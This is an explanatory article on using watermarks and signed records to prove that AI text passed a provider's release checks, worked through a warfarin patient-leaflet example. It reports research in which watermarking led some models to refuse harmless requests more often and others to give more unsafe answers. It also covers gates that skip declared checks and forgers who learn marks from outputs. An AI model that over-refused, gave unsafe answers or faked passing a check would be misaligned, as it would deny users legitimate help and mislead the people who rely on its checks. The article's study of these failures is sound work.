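# Unforgeable watermarks as proof that an AI output passed its release checks

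## What a release check is and what a mark would have to prove

In artificial intelligence, a watermark is a signal in content, such as a pattern in word choice, that readers do not notice but a program called a detector can find. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would carry a mark too (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026). A watermark is unforgeable if someone who has collected many marked texts still cannot write a new one, substantially different from all of them, that the detector accepts.

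Companies use these marks to show that a machine helped to write a text. An unforgeable mark might also show that the text passed a release check, which is a test that many AI providers run on an output before a user sees it. If a provider marked only the outputs that passed, and nobody else could make the mark, someone who found the text weeks later in another document might take the mark as evidence that it had passed.

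Suppose a hospital buys patient leaflets from outside suppliers, who draft them with an AI model. The hospital accepts an AI-drafted leaflet only if it carries the model provider's mark. One leaflet explains how to take warfarin, a blood thinner, at home, including doses and painkillers to avoid. It arrives as text pasted into an email. The pharmacist who tests it for the mark is the verifier, the person who has the text but did not see how it was produced.

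### The check and the gate

A release check is any test that a provider applies to an AI output before releasing it. The gate is the component that runs the test and releases or withholds the output.

The simplest check is a fixed rule, such as one that blocks any leaflet with a daily dose above a set limit. A safety classifier is a second model trained to sort texts into safe and unsafe. It usually returns a score, and the provider sets the highest acceptable score. A fact checker compares the statements in a text with outside sources. A provider can also have a person read the draft, ideally a clinician if it is a leaflet on warfarin.

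Some of these checks take much longer than others. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) timed two of them on ordinary servers. The classifier Llama Guard 3 took about 0.4 seconds per example. Loki, an open-source tool that extracts the claims in an answer and searches the web for evidence on each, took about 16 seconds. A provider with millions of users has an incentive to run the fast check on every output and the slow one on few, so passing the release check can mean different things for different products.

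In the system Jin and colleagues built, the gate is a wrapper program around an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act in several steps). Everything that enters or leaves the agent goes through the wrapper. Depending on how the provider programs it, a gate that finds a problem can block the answer, request a new draft, or pass the case to a human reviewer.

The gate ordinarily leaves no trace in the text, so a leaflet that passed it looks the same as one that never went through it. Like the pharmacist, users of an agent that somebody else runs have the developer's word that a check ran but no way to confirm it.

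### Keys, hashes and digital signatures

Evidence that travels with a text must depend on something the provider has and a forger lacks. In practice, this is a key, a number too long to guess.

*Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop at Google, distinguishes two ways of using keys in a watermark. In a secret-key scheme, the same key writes and reads the mark. In a publicly verifiable scheme, the provider writes the mark with a private key and publishes a matching public key that can only read it. If the provider gave the hospital the key of a secret-key scheme, the hospital could write marks as well as read them, and so could anyone who copied the key from its computers. The provider can avoid this by keeping the key and testing texts on request, but then the pharmacist has to trust the provider's answer.

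Digital signatures use a private key, a public key and a hash. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can stand in for the whole text.

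To sign a leaflet *m*, the provider computes its hash H(*m*) and combines it with the private key *sk* to get a signature σ = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)). The pharmacist hashes the leaflet that arrived and runs a verification program on that hash, the signature and the provider's public key. The program accepts only if the signature is valid for that hash and key. *Digital Signatures*, from the United States standards agency NIST, says acceptance shows that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can use the signature as evidence before a third party, because the signer cannot easily disown it later. A valid signature does not show that the text is true or that anyone had checked it.

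### Three ways to carry the proof

A provider can attach its evidence to a leaflet as a watermark in the wording, a detached signature that accompanies the text, or signed metadata inside a file.

The watermark needs no container because it is part of the text. A key influences which of several equally suitable words the model picks, and the resulting pattern remains when someone copies the text into an email. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) separates fragile watermarks, which become invalid after mild changes, from robust ones, which are designed to withstand some alteration. The text watermarks that companies now use are robust, at least against light editing.

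A detached signature has no such tolerance. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a design in which the server software that runs an agent hashes each output at release. The software then signs a record containing the hash, the operator's name, an expiry time and a random number that helps a verifier spot a reused record. The agent never holds the signing key. A verifier recomputes the hash over the exact bytes received, so verification fails if the supplier's email program turns straight quotation marks into curly ones. The record also has optional fields for policy information, where a provider could name the check it ran.

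Signed metadata puts a signature and a short statement into the file. For example, when Claude produces an image file of a supported type, it attaches a "cryptographically signed note" in an open format named C2PA (Anthropic, *How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026). Such a note can disappear when somebody re-saves the file or takes a screenshot, and the pasted leaflet has no file to hold it. The European Union's code of practice on marking AI content generally calls for signed metadata and a watermark together, but accepts a single layer of marking for free-form text, which cannot reliably keep metadata (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, *Watermarking*, 2026).

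Two carriers can contradict each other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), Nemecek, He and colleagues demonstrate images with a validly signed C2PA record that attributes the work to a human and a watermark in the pixels that contradicts it. Software that verifies one carrier does not check the other.

The watermark is therefore the only one of the three likely to arrive with the pasted leaflet without special arrangements. The hospital could instead require suppliers to send a signature with an unaltered copy of the text. That would give the hospital stronger evidence, but everyone who handles the leaflet would have to follow a stricter procedure.

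### Proof of origin and proof of checking

Researchers developed text watermarks to show where a text came from. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed one to make machine-written text detectable and so limit its harms. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, likewise say the original purpose was to tell AI text from honest human writing. A model's owner can also use a watermark to filter the model's old output from new training data.

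According to Anthropic, a watermark can establish only that Claude was likely involved with the content at some point, and cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* similarly describes a watermark as "a provenance signal, not a truth signal." Watermarking may even coincide with worse behaviour. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) gives examples in which a small open model refused harmful requests without watermarking but complied when it was applied.

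Watermarks could also serve as proof of checking, but few sources discuss this use directly. The closest is a short passage in which Christodorescu and colleagues list plausible uses for watermarks despite their weaknesses, including verifying legal documents and other sensitive data. Removing the mark is not a great concern in that case, because a document without it fails to verify. The main concern is spoofing, which means producing a marked version of content that had no mark. They see publicly verifiable schemes as the answer to spoofing, and also note that extra metadata could do the same job without altering the content. Even this use verifies only whose document it is, and a hospital would also need evidence that the document was checked.

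*Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) groups the potter's mark with the assayer's hallmark on silver, as ways of binding an object to its maker. For the hospital, the difference between them matters more. A potter can stamp every pot, good or bad, whereas an assay office marks silver only after testing that it meets the standard. Today's AI watermarks resemble the potter's mark. No provider appears to offer a watermark that certifies a passed release check, so that kind remains a proposal.

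### Five claims behind one mark

The pharmacist wants to go from "this text is marked" to "this text is safe to use". That step needs five claims, all of them true at once:

1. The detector's positive result is not chance.
2. Only the key holder could have made the mark.
3. The key holder marks only what passed the release check.
4. The text in hand is the text that the gate checked.
5. The check was a good one.

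A watermark detector runs a statistical test, so some unmarked texts will fit the pattern by chance. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that the detector reports as marked. At a rate of 1%, a hospital that tested 1,000 unmarked leaflets would accept about ten. Providers can set the rate far lower, but the detector will then miss more genuine marks. Cryptographers call a scheme sound if content made without knowledge of the key or marked outputs almost never tests positive. The chance of an accidental match is negligible for a digital signature.

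Soundness protects the hospital against coincidence, but a supplier whose leaflet failed the check has a motive to cheat. The supplier is also a customer of the AI provider and can collect as many marked texts as it will pay for. As Lin and colleagues point out, a forger may learn from marked outputs, the detector's answers or a published verification key, and soundness assumes an attacker who has none of these. Unforgeability is a stronger property that protects against such a forger. It still assumes that nobody has stolen the provider's private key, because a forger with that key can produce marks that no detector could tell from the provider's own.

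The mathematics of the mark does not constrain the key holder. If an engineer switches off the fact checker, or the gate treats a check that timed out as a pass, the provider's system can go on marking leaflets, and every mark will verify. Jin and colleagues focus on this threat, in which a developer skips or alters the declared check through negligence or malice. Liu and Yu's design detects changes to a signed output, but it also relies on the operator's software to sign faithfully. The hospital needs faithful marking, which means that the provider marks exactly the outputs it has declared it will mark. Outsiders can do little to verify this at present. Nemecek and colleagues studied a related problem, how providers manage the keys for their current text marks, and concluded that no external experiment can settle the dispute and that verification would require independent audits by bodies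 that do not yet exist.

Since August 2026, European law has required providers to mark AI-generated content as such, with some exceptions, whether or not the content passed any check. A provider that also wanted to certify that text had passed its checks would therefore need a separate mark or key, unless it could guarantee that no unchecked text left its systems.

Even if the provider is honest and the mark is real, the supplier may have edited the leaflet after release. A robust watermark is meant to survive small edits, so it needs a closeness rule, a stated test of whether an edited text still counts as the original. Under a rule that tolerates replacing up to 10% of the words, a 300-word leaflet could differ from the original in 30 places. Changing "never" to "always" in "Never take ibuprofen with warfarin" would make the leaflet dangerous, and the mark may well still verify. Lin and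 colleagues concede that no single rule is likely to capture every case in which a text deserves attribution to its source, and they propose that the verifier should also be able to recover the original passage and compare. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* similarly warns that others may have modified marked content or combined it with other material. A digital signature would detect the altered warning, but it would also fail to verify after a nurse corrected the ward's telephone number.

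The quality of the check also matters. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, a public collection of user conversations with chatbots. It caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 87% of the examples it labelled safe were actually safe. They warn developers against presenting proof that a check ran as proof of safety. Christodorescu and colleagues make a similar point about red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. They argue that it isn't enough to state that a model passed, because much depends on how thorough the testers were.

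The check also has to suit the use. A classifier for toxic language may pass a leaflet that gives ten times the correct dose of warfarin. Before relying on the mark, the hospital would need to know which check the provider ran and how often it misses dosing errors.

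## How a statistical watermark is written and read

The text watermarks now in use are statistical, meaning the detector tests whether the words agree with the provider's key more often than they would by chance. How the provider writes the mark and how the detector looks for it determine whether a positive result could be chance.

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and a typical vocabulary has 50,000 or more. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The program then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. After "If you miss a dose, ask your", for example, a model might give "doctor" 60%, "pharmacist" 30% and "nurse" 10%. Any of the three might be acceptable in a leaflet, and a watermark makes use of the choice among them.

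### The green-list scheme

The scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023 is the easiest to follow, and later schemes keep much of its structure. The program repeats five steps for every token:

1. The model computes the logits for the next token from the text so far.
2. The program hashes the previous token and uses the result to seed a random number generator. The generator's output looks random, but the same seed always gives the same output.
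3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. The program adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and converts the logits to probabilities.
5. It draws the next token from these adjusted probabilities.

A provider can include a secret key in the hash, so that outsiders cannot work out the lists. If *l*ₖ is the original logit of a green token *k*, its new probability is

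p̂ₖ = exp(*l*ₖ + δ) / (Σ_red exp(*l*ᵢ) + Σ_green exp(*l*ᵢ + δ))

Suppose two words are equally likely, one green and one red, and δ is 2. The green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If a red word instead starts at 99% and the only alternative is green, the red word's probability falls only to 93%. The bias therefore acts mainly where more than one word is likely. A stricter version forbids red words, which fails when the next word after "Barack" should be "Obama" and "Obama" is red.

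The detector does not need the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position from the token before it, then counts the green tokens. If a text has *T* tokens and *G* of them are green, the test statistic is

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The score *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what chance would give. In a 200-token leaflet with half the vocabulary green at each step, chance would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If the detector counts 140, *z* is 40/7.07, or about 5.7. A text written without knowledge of the lists would score that high about eight times in a billion.

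Kirchenbauer and colleagues classified a text as watermarked if *z* > 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. They had OPT-1.3B, a small open model, continue about 500 news-style passages for 200 tokens each, with γ at 0.5 and δ at 2. The continuations averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector flagged 98.4% of the continuations as watermarked.

These false positive rates hold only if every position is an independent test. Repetition violates this condition because the same pair of tokens always gets the same colour. A person who writes "ask your pharmacist" ten times in a leaflet could get ten green tokens from one chance match. To correct for this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues prefer to count a repeated sequence only the first time it appears.

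### Keeping the model's own probabilities

The green list makes some tokens more likely than the model's own probabilities would, which can lower the quality of the text. A distortion-free watermark avoids this. Any one key still favours some tokens, but averaged over all possible keys, each token keeps exactly the probability the model assigned it.

The earliest statistical watermarking scheme is Gumbel-max, by Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *TextSeal2*, a paper from Meta. The key and the last few tokens determine a number *R* between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. The program picks the token with the largest *R*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the model's probability for that token.

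Suppose the key gives "doctor" 0.5, "pharmacist" 0.9 and "nurse" 0.6. With the probabilities above, the three values are about 0.31, 0.70 and 0.006, so "pharmacist" goes in the leaflet. Another key might have selected "doctor". The rule is equivalent to choosing the token with the smallest ratio −ln *R* / *p*. Because −ln *R* follows an exponential distribution, each token's chance of having the smallest ratio is its probability *p*. Across random keys, "doctor" is therefore chosen 60% of the time, just as it would be without a watermark.

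To read the mark, the detector recomputes *R* for each token in the text and gives the token a score of −ln(1 − *R*). In unmarked text the scores average 1. In marked text the selected tokens tend to have high values of *R*, so their scores average more than 1. For example, "pharmacist", with an *R* of 0.9, scores 2.3. The detector adds up the scores and compares the total with the known distribution for unmarked text.

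A drawback of Gumbel-max for chatbots is that, once the key is fixed, the same prompt always produces the same answer. Newer schemes add randomness to vary the answers, which weakens the mark. SynthID-Text, the watermark in Google's Gemini, draws candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and holds a tournament among them, using keyed numbers to decide the winners. Anthropic uses a version of this method for Claude, according to *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on the research blog Blopig.

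### Why predictable text carries little signal

Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. If the possible tokens have probabilities *p*ᵢ, the entropy in bits is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, while two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% give about 0.08 bits.

Sander and colleagues show that a distortion-free scheme can gain no more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes. If the model would almost certainly have written a token anyway, its presence is almost no evidence about the key. In a SynthID-style tournament, according to Blopig, a token with probability 0.94 fills nearly every slot and wins regardless of its keyed number.

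Green lists have a similar limit. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured how spread out the probabilities were with a quantity they call spike entropy, *S* = Σ *p*ᵢ/(1 + *c* *p*ᵢ), where *c* depends on γ and δ. They proved that a marked text should contain on average at least

γα*TS* / (1 + (α − 1)γ)

green tokens, where α is exp(δ). Their OPT texts had an average *S* of 0.807, which gives a minimum of about 142 green tokens out of 200. Most of the marks that the detector missed were in low-entropy texts, typically ones where the model was reciting something it had memorised. When they set aside the quarter of texts with the lowest spike entropy, the detector found every remaining mark.

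Later work has not solved the problem. In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) single out computer code as especially hard to mark. Mathematics is also difficult because a correct calculation, like correct code, leaves few acceptable next tokens. In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues compared eight watermarking methods on seven tasks and found that the methods struggled to perform consistently across three levels of entropy.

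The prompt for the warfarin leaflet specifies the drug and a 5 mg dose, so the model has little freedom in the line that states them. Most of the evidence for the mark would come from the introduction and the general advice, where the model has more freedom. The detector could therefore find strong evidence for the mark in the leaflet as a whole but almost none in the line that states the dose.

### OpenAI's textGrain

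In October 2026 OpenAI announced textGrain, a watermark it is introducing for ChatGPT users in the European Union. Its developers choose what share of each token's entropy the key may use, and the rest remains available for variety.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, restate the mechanism from OpenAI's technical report. For each token, the program does the following:

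1. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into *B* blocks. It also fills a table of *B* rows and *m* columns with random-looking scores, *G*(*b*, *j*).
2. It adds up the model's probabilities within each block.
3. It computes a second table, π(*b*, *j*), in which each row adds up to the probability of its block and each column adds up to 1/*m*. Among the tables that fit the budget, it takes the one with the largest Σ π(*b*, *j*)*G*(*b*, *j*), which puts as much probability as possible on high scores.
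4. It uses the key to select a column, draws a block at random from that column, and then draws a token from the block in proportion to the model's own probabilities.

The budget is the condition *D*(π ‖ *P* ⊗ 1/*m*) ≤ β*H*(*P*). The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how strongly the choice of block depends on the column. *H*(*P*) is the entropy of the next token, and β is the share of it the developers allow. If β is zero, the key has no influence, so the text carries no mark.

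Suppose "doctor" and "pharmacist" are the only candidates, are equally likely, and are in separate blocks. There are two columns, and the scores favour "doctor" in column 1 and "pharmacist" in column 2. With a budget of about 28% of the entropy, the program can give "doctor" an 80% chance in column 1 and a 20% chance in column 2. The key is equally likely to select either column, so "doctor" keeps its 50% chance overall. Even with the key fixed, the program might write either word, so two users with the same prompt can get different answers.

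The detector needs only the text and the secret key, according to Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*. It rebuilds the blocks, the scores and the selected column at each position, then looks up the score for the block that contains the actual token. It converts that score to a percentile *Y* between 0 and 1 and adds up −ln(1 − *Y*) over the text, much as in Gumbel-max. It scores each stretch of preceding tokens only the first time it occurs.

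OpenAI's published results come from a detector with a target false positive rate of 1%. Desmarais's *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* reports that, on answers to psychology questions, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token passages. Detection is significantly lower for mathematics and cooking recipes, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch*. A 300-word leaflet is about 400 tokens long, so on the psychology figures the hospital would reject about one genuine leaflet in 20, even if nobody had edited it. It would reject genuine short dosing labels much more often.

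Editing makes a watermark harder to detect. In a separate evaluation of 400-token passages, the detector found 92% of marks before any edits, 66% after OpenAI replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and 17% after it replaced up to 25%. Desmarais reports that changing one word can disrupt detection at several positions, because the detector uses preceding tokens to work out which tokens the key favoured. If the hospital's closeness rule allowed 10% of the words to change, about a third of the leaflets edited to that limit would fail the watermark check.

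A stronger mark in a longer text can survive much more editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a 1,000-token text from the harsh version of their scheme, in which every token is green. Someone who knew the lists and changed 200 tokens could turn at most 400 red, because each change affects only that token and the next one. The remaining 600 green tokens would still give a *z* of about 6.3. But banning red tokens entirely damages the text too much for ordinary use.

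OpenAI says textGrain matched or exceeded SynthID-Text in its own tests, which independent researchers have yet to verify. Sander and colleagues, who work for a competitor, tested both on the open model Qwen3.5-9B with a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. Each detector found 89% of marked 200-token answers. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 80% because the model and settings differ.

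The way a provider runs its model can also weaken the mark. In speculative decoding, a common way to save time, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. In tests, detection of textGrain fell to 67% with this method. OpenAI's version of speculative decoding raised it to 84%, but the large model then produced about 5% fewer tokens per round.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee argue that textGrain is inherently harder to detect than Gumbel-max in predictable text, though they have not yet published their full proofs. In their results for long texts, halving the probability that the next token differs from the model's first choice means that a textGrain detector needs about four times as much text to work reliably, while a Gumbel-max detector needs about twice as much. They attribute the difference to textGrain's small, fixed number of columns. More columns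 would help when entropy is high, but would require more computation for every token. They also propose a different test on the same scores that should miss fewer marks, so OpenAI may be able to improve detection without changing how it writes the mark.

### Setting the threshold for a certificate

A false positive rate of 1% may be acceptable for a first guess about where a text came from, but it is high for a certificate. If suppliers sent the hospital 10,000 leaflets that had never been through the release check, about 100 would seem approved. If they also sent 100 that had passed, and the detector found 95 of those, more than half of the roughly 195 leaflets that seemed approved would be unchecked.

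A supplier can also try more than once, without knowing the key. If it rewords a failed leaflet 100 times and each version has an independent 1% chance of testing positive, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. At the green-list threshold, where each version's chance is 3 in 100,000, this falls to about 0.3%.

The table shows how much more often a detector misses a green-list mark with γ at 0.5 as the threshold gets stricter, assuming each token in a marked text independently has a 70% chance of being green.

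| False positive rate | Unchecked texts approved per 10,000 | Genuine marks missed, 200 tokens | Genuine marks missed, 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001 | 65% | 1% |

Doubling the length of the text makes even the strictest threshold workable, because the signal grows faster than the noise. In the OPT experiment, the detector missed 1.6% of watermarks, whereas Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated from the average green count that it should miss about one in two million. The actual rate was higher because some texts are far more predictable than others.

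The trade-off looks worse for textGrain at the strength OpenAI tested. If the total scores of marked and unmarked passages follow bell curves of the same width, OpenAI's detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate imply that a threshold of 3 in 100,000 would find only about a fifth of marked 200-token passages and half of 400-token ones. This is a rough estimate, and the loss could be smaller if the marks are very strong in some passages and very weak in others. OpenAI could also raise β to strengthen the mark, but this would make answers less varied.

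A missed mark usually causes a delay for the hospital, because the pharmacist has to send back a good leaflet or review it by hand. A false approval could let an unchecked leaflet reach a patient. The hospital would therefore do better with a strict threshold and a minimum length, even if it had to reject many genuine leaflets. Neither measure would stop a supplier who had learned from marked texts which words the key makes more likely.

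## Making the mark depend on the check

A model adds a statistical watermark as it generates the text, so the mark is complete when the text is. For a leaflet with tokens *x*₁ to *x*_T, the program uses the key to pick *x*₁ before *x*₂ exists. A check on the finished text gives a verdict *C*(*x*₁, …, *x*_T) that depends on every token, so it comes too late to influence the mark. Drafts that the gate later rejects are marked just like the ones it approves. A positive result from the detector is therefore evidence that the model wrote the text, but not that the gate passed it.

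Anthropic applies its watermark at the level of the model, so the mark appears in text from every Claude product, and also when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services. A company that built a leaflet service on Claude would run its own dosing check on text that already carried the mark.

If a provider marked only the end of the text, the gate would check the body of the leaflet, and the model would then add a marked closing paragraph. A supplier could cut that paragraph from an approved leaflet and paste it under a rejected one. To prevent this, the mark would have to depend on the exact wording of the body, so that it would no longer match the body after any edit.

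Three other designs are more practical. The provider can mark every draft but release only those that pass. It can check an unmarked draft, then rewrite it to add the watermark. Or it can leave the wording unchanged and have the gate sign a separate record of the verdict.

### Withholding marked drafts until they pass

The simplest design leaves the watermark unchanged. The model writes a marked draft, and the gate releases it to the user only if it passes the check. As long as no rejected draft gets out and no other product uses the same key, a marked text must have passed.

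An advantage of this order is that the gate checks the text with the watermark in it. A provider that tested its model with the watermark off could miss a change in the model's behaviour. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* compared four small open models with and without a green-list mark and a Gumbel-max mark, using 3,819 harmful requests and 680 harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

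The effects differed sharply between models. Phi-3-Mini's refusals of harmless requests rose by 14.2% under the green-list mark and 43.5% under Gumbel-max. Qwen2-7B became less cautious. Under the same two marks, its refusals of harmless requests fell by 7.0% and 9.1%, and its unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%. LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B refused harmless requests about as often as before. Two larger models, Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B, gave more unsafe answers with either mark.

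A green list is chosen without regard to meaning, so the words a model would use to refuse may be red. The result for Gumbel-max is more surprising, because that scheme preserves the model's probabilities on average over all keys. It may arise because chat software ends every prompt with the same few tokens. A fixed key would then favour the same first word in every answer, and that word often determines whether the answer is a refusal. The main experiments used a temperature of 1, which makes answers more varied than many products allow, but the researchers found appreciable effects at any temperature above 0.6.

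Their remedy was to generate two to four marked drafts and have a second model, trained on human preferences, pick the best. This largely restored the original behaviour and barely affected detection. With LLaMA-8B, picking the better of two drafts raised the share of Gumbel-max marks that the detector missed from 2.5% to 3.3%. For green-list marks, it stayed at about 6.5%. A gate can therefore choose among marked drafts without making the mark much harder to detect.

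The design fails if a rejected draft leaks, because its mark is as valid as the mark on an approved one. An engineer might copy a rejected leaflet into a bug report, or the gate might return it to the supplier with an explanation of what was wrong. Anyone with that copy then has a dangerous leaflet that verifies. The provider cannot cancel the mark on a single text without retiring the key, which would also remove the proof from every approved leaflet marked with that key.

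Streaming routinely causes the same failure. Chatbots usually show each word as the model writes it, so the user has most of a marked text before any check on the whole can finish. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) note that waiting for the complete output causes long delays. They trained a monitor that reads the text as it appears and can stop it early. The monitor scored above 0.95 on F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful answers a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are right. On average, it needed the first 18% of the tokens.

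*Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents a monitor called StreamGuard, which estimates from a partial answer how harmful the likely continuations are. On standard tests of streamed output, its 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 81.9 out of 100, compared with 80.4 for an existing monitor of the same size. A 1-billion-parameter version had a miss rate of 3.5%.

Monitors like these suit harmful conversations, which often show early where they are heading, better than they suit leaflets. If the wrong dose comes at token 350 of 400, the supplier already has 350 marked tokens when the monitor stops the text, which is plenty for a detector to find the mark. And no monitor can tell from the first half of a leaflet that the second half will omit the warning about bleeding. A provider that wanted its mark to certify leaflets would have to turn streaming off and make the supplier wait until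 the whole text had been checked. That delay is reasonable for a document that a hospital will use for months, but less so for a chatbot.

### Checking first and marking afterwards

The gate could instead check an unmarked draft and add the watermark only if the draft passes. A finished text has no random word choices left for a key to influence, so a model has to rewrite it to add the watermark. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues at Meta tested this kind of rewriting in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025). Their program splits a text into passages and has a language model rephrase each one without changing its meaning. The model adds the watermark as it picks the new words, and the detector later adds up the evidence from all the passages.

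The method worked well on books and Wikipedia articles, but most versions did poorly on computer code, where a small change of wording can break a program. Larger models preserved the meaning better but left weaker marks, because their word choices were more predictable. A hospital would want a larger model for a leaflet on warfarin, despite the weaker mark. The provider could also exempt the dosing line from rewriting, but that line would then carry no mark.

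Rewriting creates a text that the gate has not checked. "Do not take ibuprofen unless your doctor agrees" might become "Ask your doctor about taking ibuprofen", which is a weaker warning. The gate therefore has to check the rewritten leaflet too, and withhold it until it passes. As in the previous design, a rewrite that fails must not leak, because it already carries the mark.

Checking before marking should produce fewer such texts, though. Suppose that 5% of drafts fail the first check and 1% of rewrites fail the second. From 10,000 drafts, a provider that marked everything during generation would have 500 marked failures to withhold. If it checked first and added the mark while rewriting the 9,500 approved drafts, it would have 95. The provider could also keep the watermark key away from the model that writes the drafts, and could mark a leaflet that a person had written. However, every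 approved text would need a second round of writing and a second check.

### Signing a record of the verdict

A detached signature avoids the ordering problem because the gate can produce it after the verdict without touching the text. Suppose the warfarin leaflet *m* is a text file of about 2,000 bytes. The gate does the following:

1. It runs the checks in version 4.2 of its policy for patient leaflets, which might consist of a rule on maximum doses, a fact check and a review by a pharmacist.
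2. It fixes the final file and computes the hash H(*m*).
3. It writes a short record *r* = (H(*m*), policy version, verdict, time).
4. It signs the record with its private key, giving σ = Sign(*sk*, H(*r*)).
5. It releases the leaflet together with *r* and σ.

The hospital's software first uses the gate's public key to verify σ, which shows that nobody has altered the record. It then goes through the four fields:

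| Field | Example | What the hospital's software does |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the output | SHA-256 of the file | Hashes the file that arrived and compares the two |
| Policy version | Patient leaflets 4.2 | Looks up whether the hospital accepts this policy |
| Verdict | Pass | Rejects the leaflet if the field contains anything else |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 09:32 UTC | Compares it with the dates of any withdrawn policies or keys |

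Each field prevents a particular mistake. Without the policy version, a supplier could present a leaflet that had passed a test for offensive language as if it had passed a dosing check. A gate may also sign its rejections to keep a history of them, so the verdict has to be inside the signed record. Otherwise, a supplier could change "fail" to "pass". If the provider discovers that its fact checker was faulty for a week in September, the time lets the hospital find the leaflets from that week and check them again.

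The gate's own clock is weak evidence of the time, because someone who stole the signing key could enter any date. Camera makers have the same problem. Canon warns that the capture time in its signed image records comes from the camera's internal clock and may be wrong. Its system for news organisations therefore adds timestamps from trusted outside authorities. A gate could also send σ to such an authority for a second signature.

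For a file that arrives unchanged, the signature is much stronger evidence than a watermark. A forger would have to obtain the private key, break the signature scheme or find a second text with the same hash. The hospital does not have to balance missed marks against false approvals, and the signature works as well on a ten-word dosing label as on a long leaflet. It also covers every word equally, including the dosing line, where a statistical mark has almost no signal.

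However, if a nurse retypes the leaflet and leaves out a comma, the signature no longer verifies, and the pharmacist cannot tell from the failure whether one character changed or the whole text did. If the supplier pastes the leaflet into an email without the record, the pharmacist cannot verify it at all.

A gate could tolerate a few predictable changes by tidying the text before it computes the hash, for example by converting all quotation marks to one style. The hospital's software would apply the same rules. Even rules that look harmless need care, because if the software ignored spaces, "Take 1 5 mg tablet" and "Take 15 mg tablet" would have the same hash. Publishing the signed file unchanged is safer, with any correction sent back through the gate for a new signature.

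### USERMOD: a classifier's signature on a blockchain

*Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype signed check for Ethereum, a public blockchain. People can attach a message to an Ethereum transaction, and nobody can delete it afterwards, so any check has to happen before publication. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found 867,140 transactions with informative messages between 2015 and early 2024, of which 4.3% contained toxic content such as threats, abuse or hate speech.

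In their USERMOD design, the sender gets approval in advance:

1. The sender submits the message to a classifier that the network trusts.
2. If the classifier finds it acceptable, the classifier's operator returns σ = Sign(*sk*, H(message)).
3. The sender adds σ to the end of the message and submits the transaction.
4. A builder, one of the specialist operators who assemble transactions into blocks, hashes the message and verifies σ with the classifier's public key.
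5. The builder leaves out any transaction whose readable message has no valid signature.

Xiong and colleagues compared USERMOD with BUILDERMOD, in which the builder sends each message to the classifier while assembling the block. They ran both on a private Ethereum network on a laptop, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the classifier. Validating a transaction took 5.12 microseconds without moderation. For a 100-byte message, it took about 1.1 seconds with BUILDERMOD and 66.94 microseconds with USERMOD, roughly 16,000 times faster. Under USERMOD the classifier still reads the message, but only once, before the sender submits the transaction, so the builder does not have to wait.

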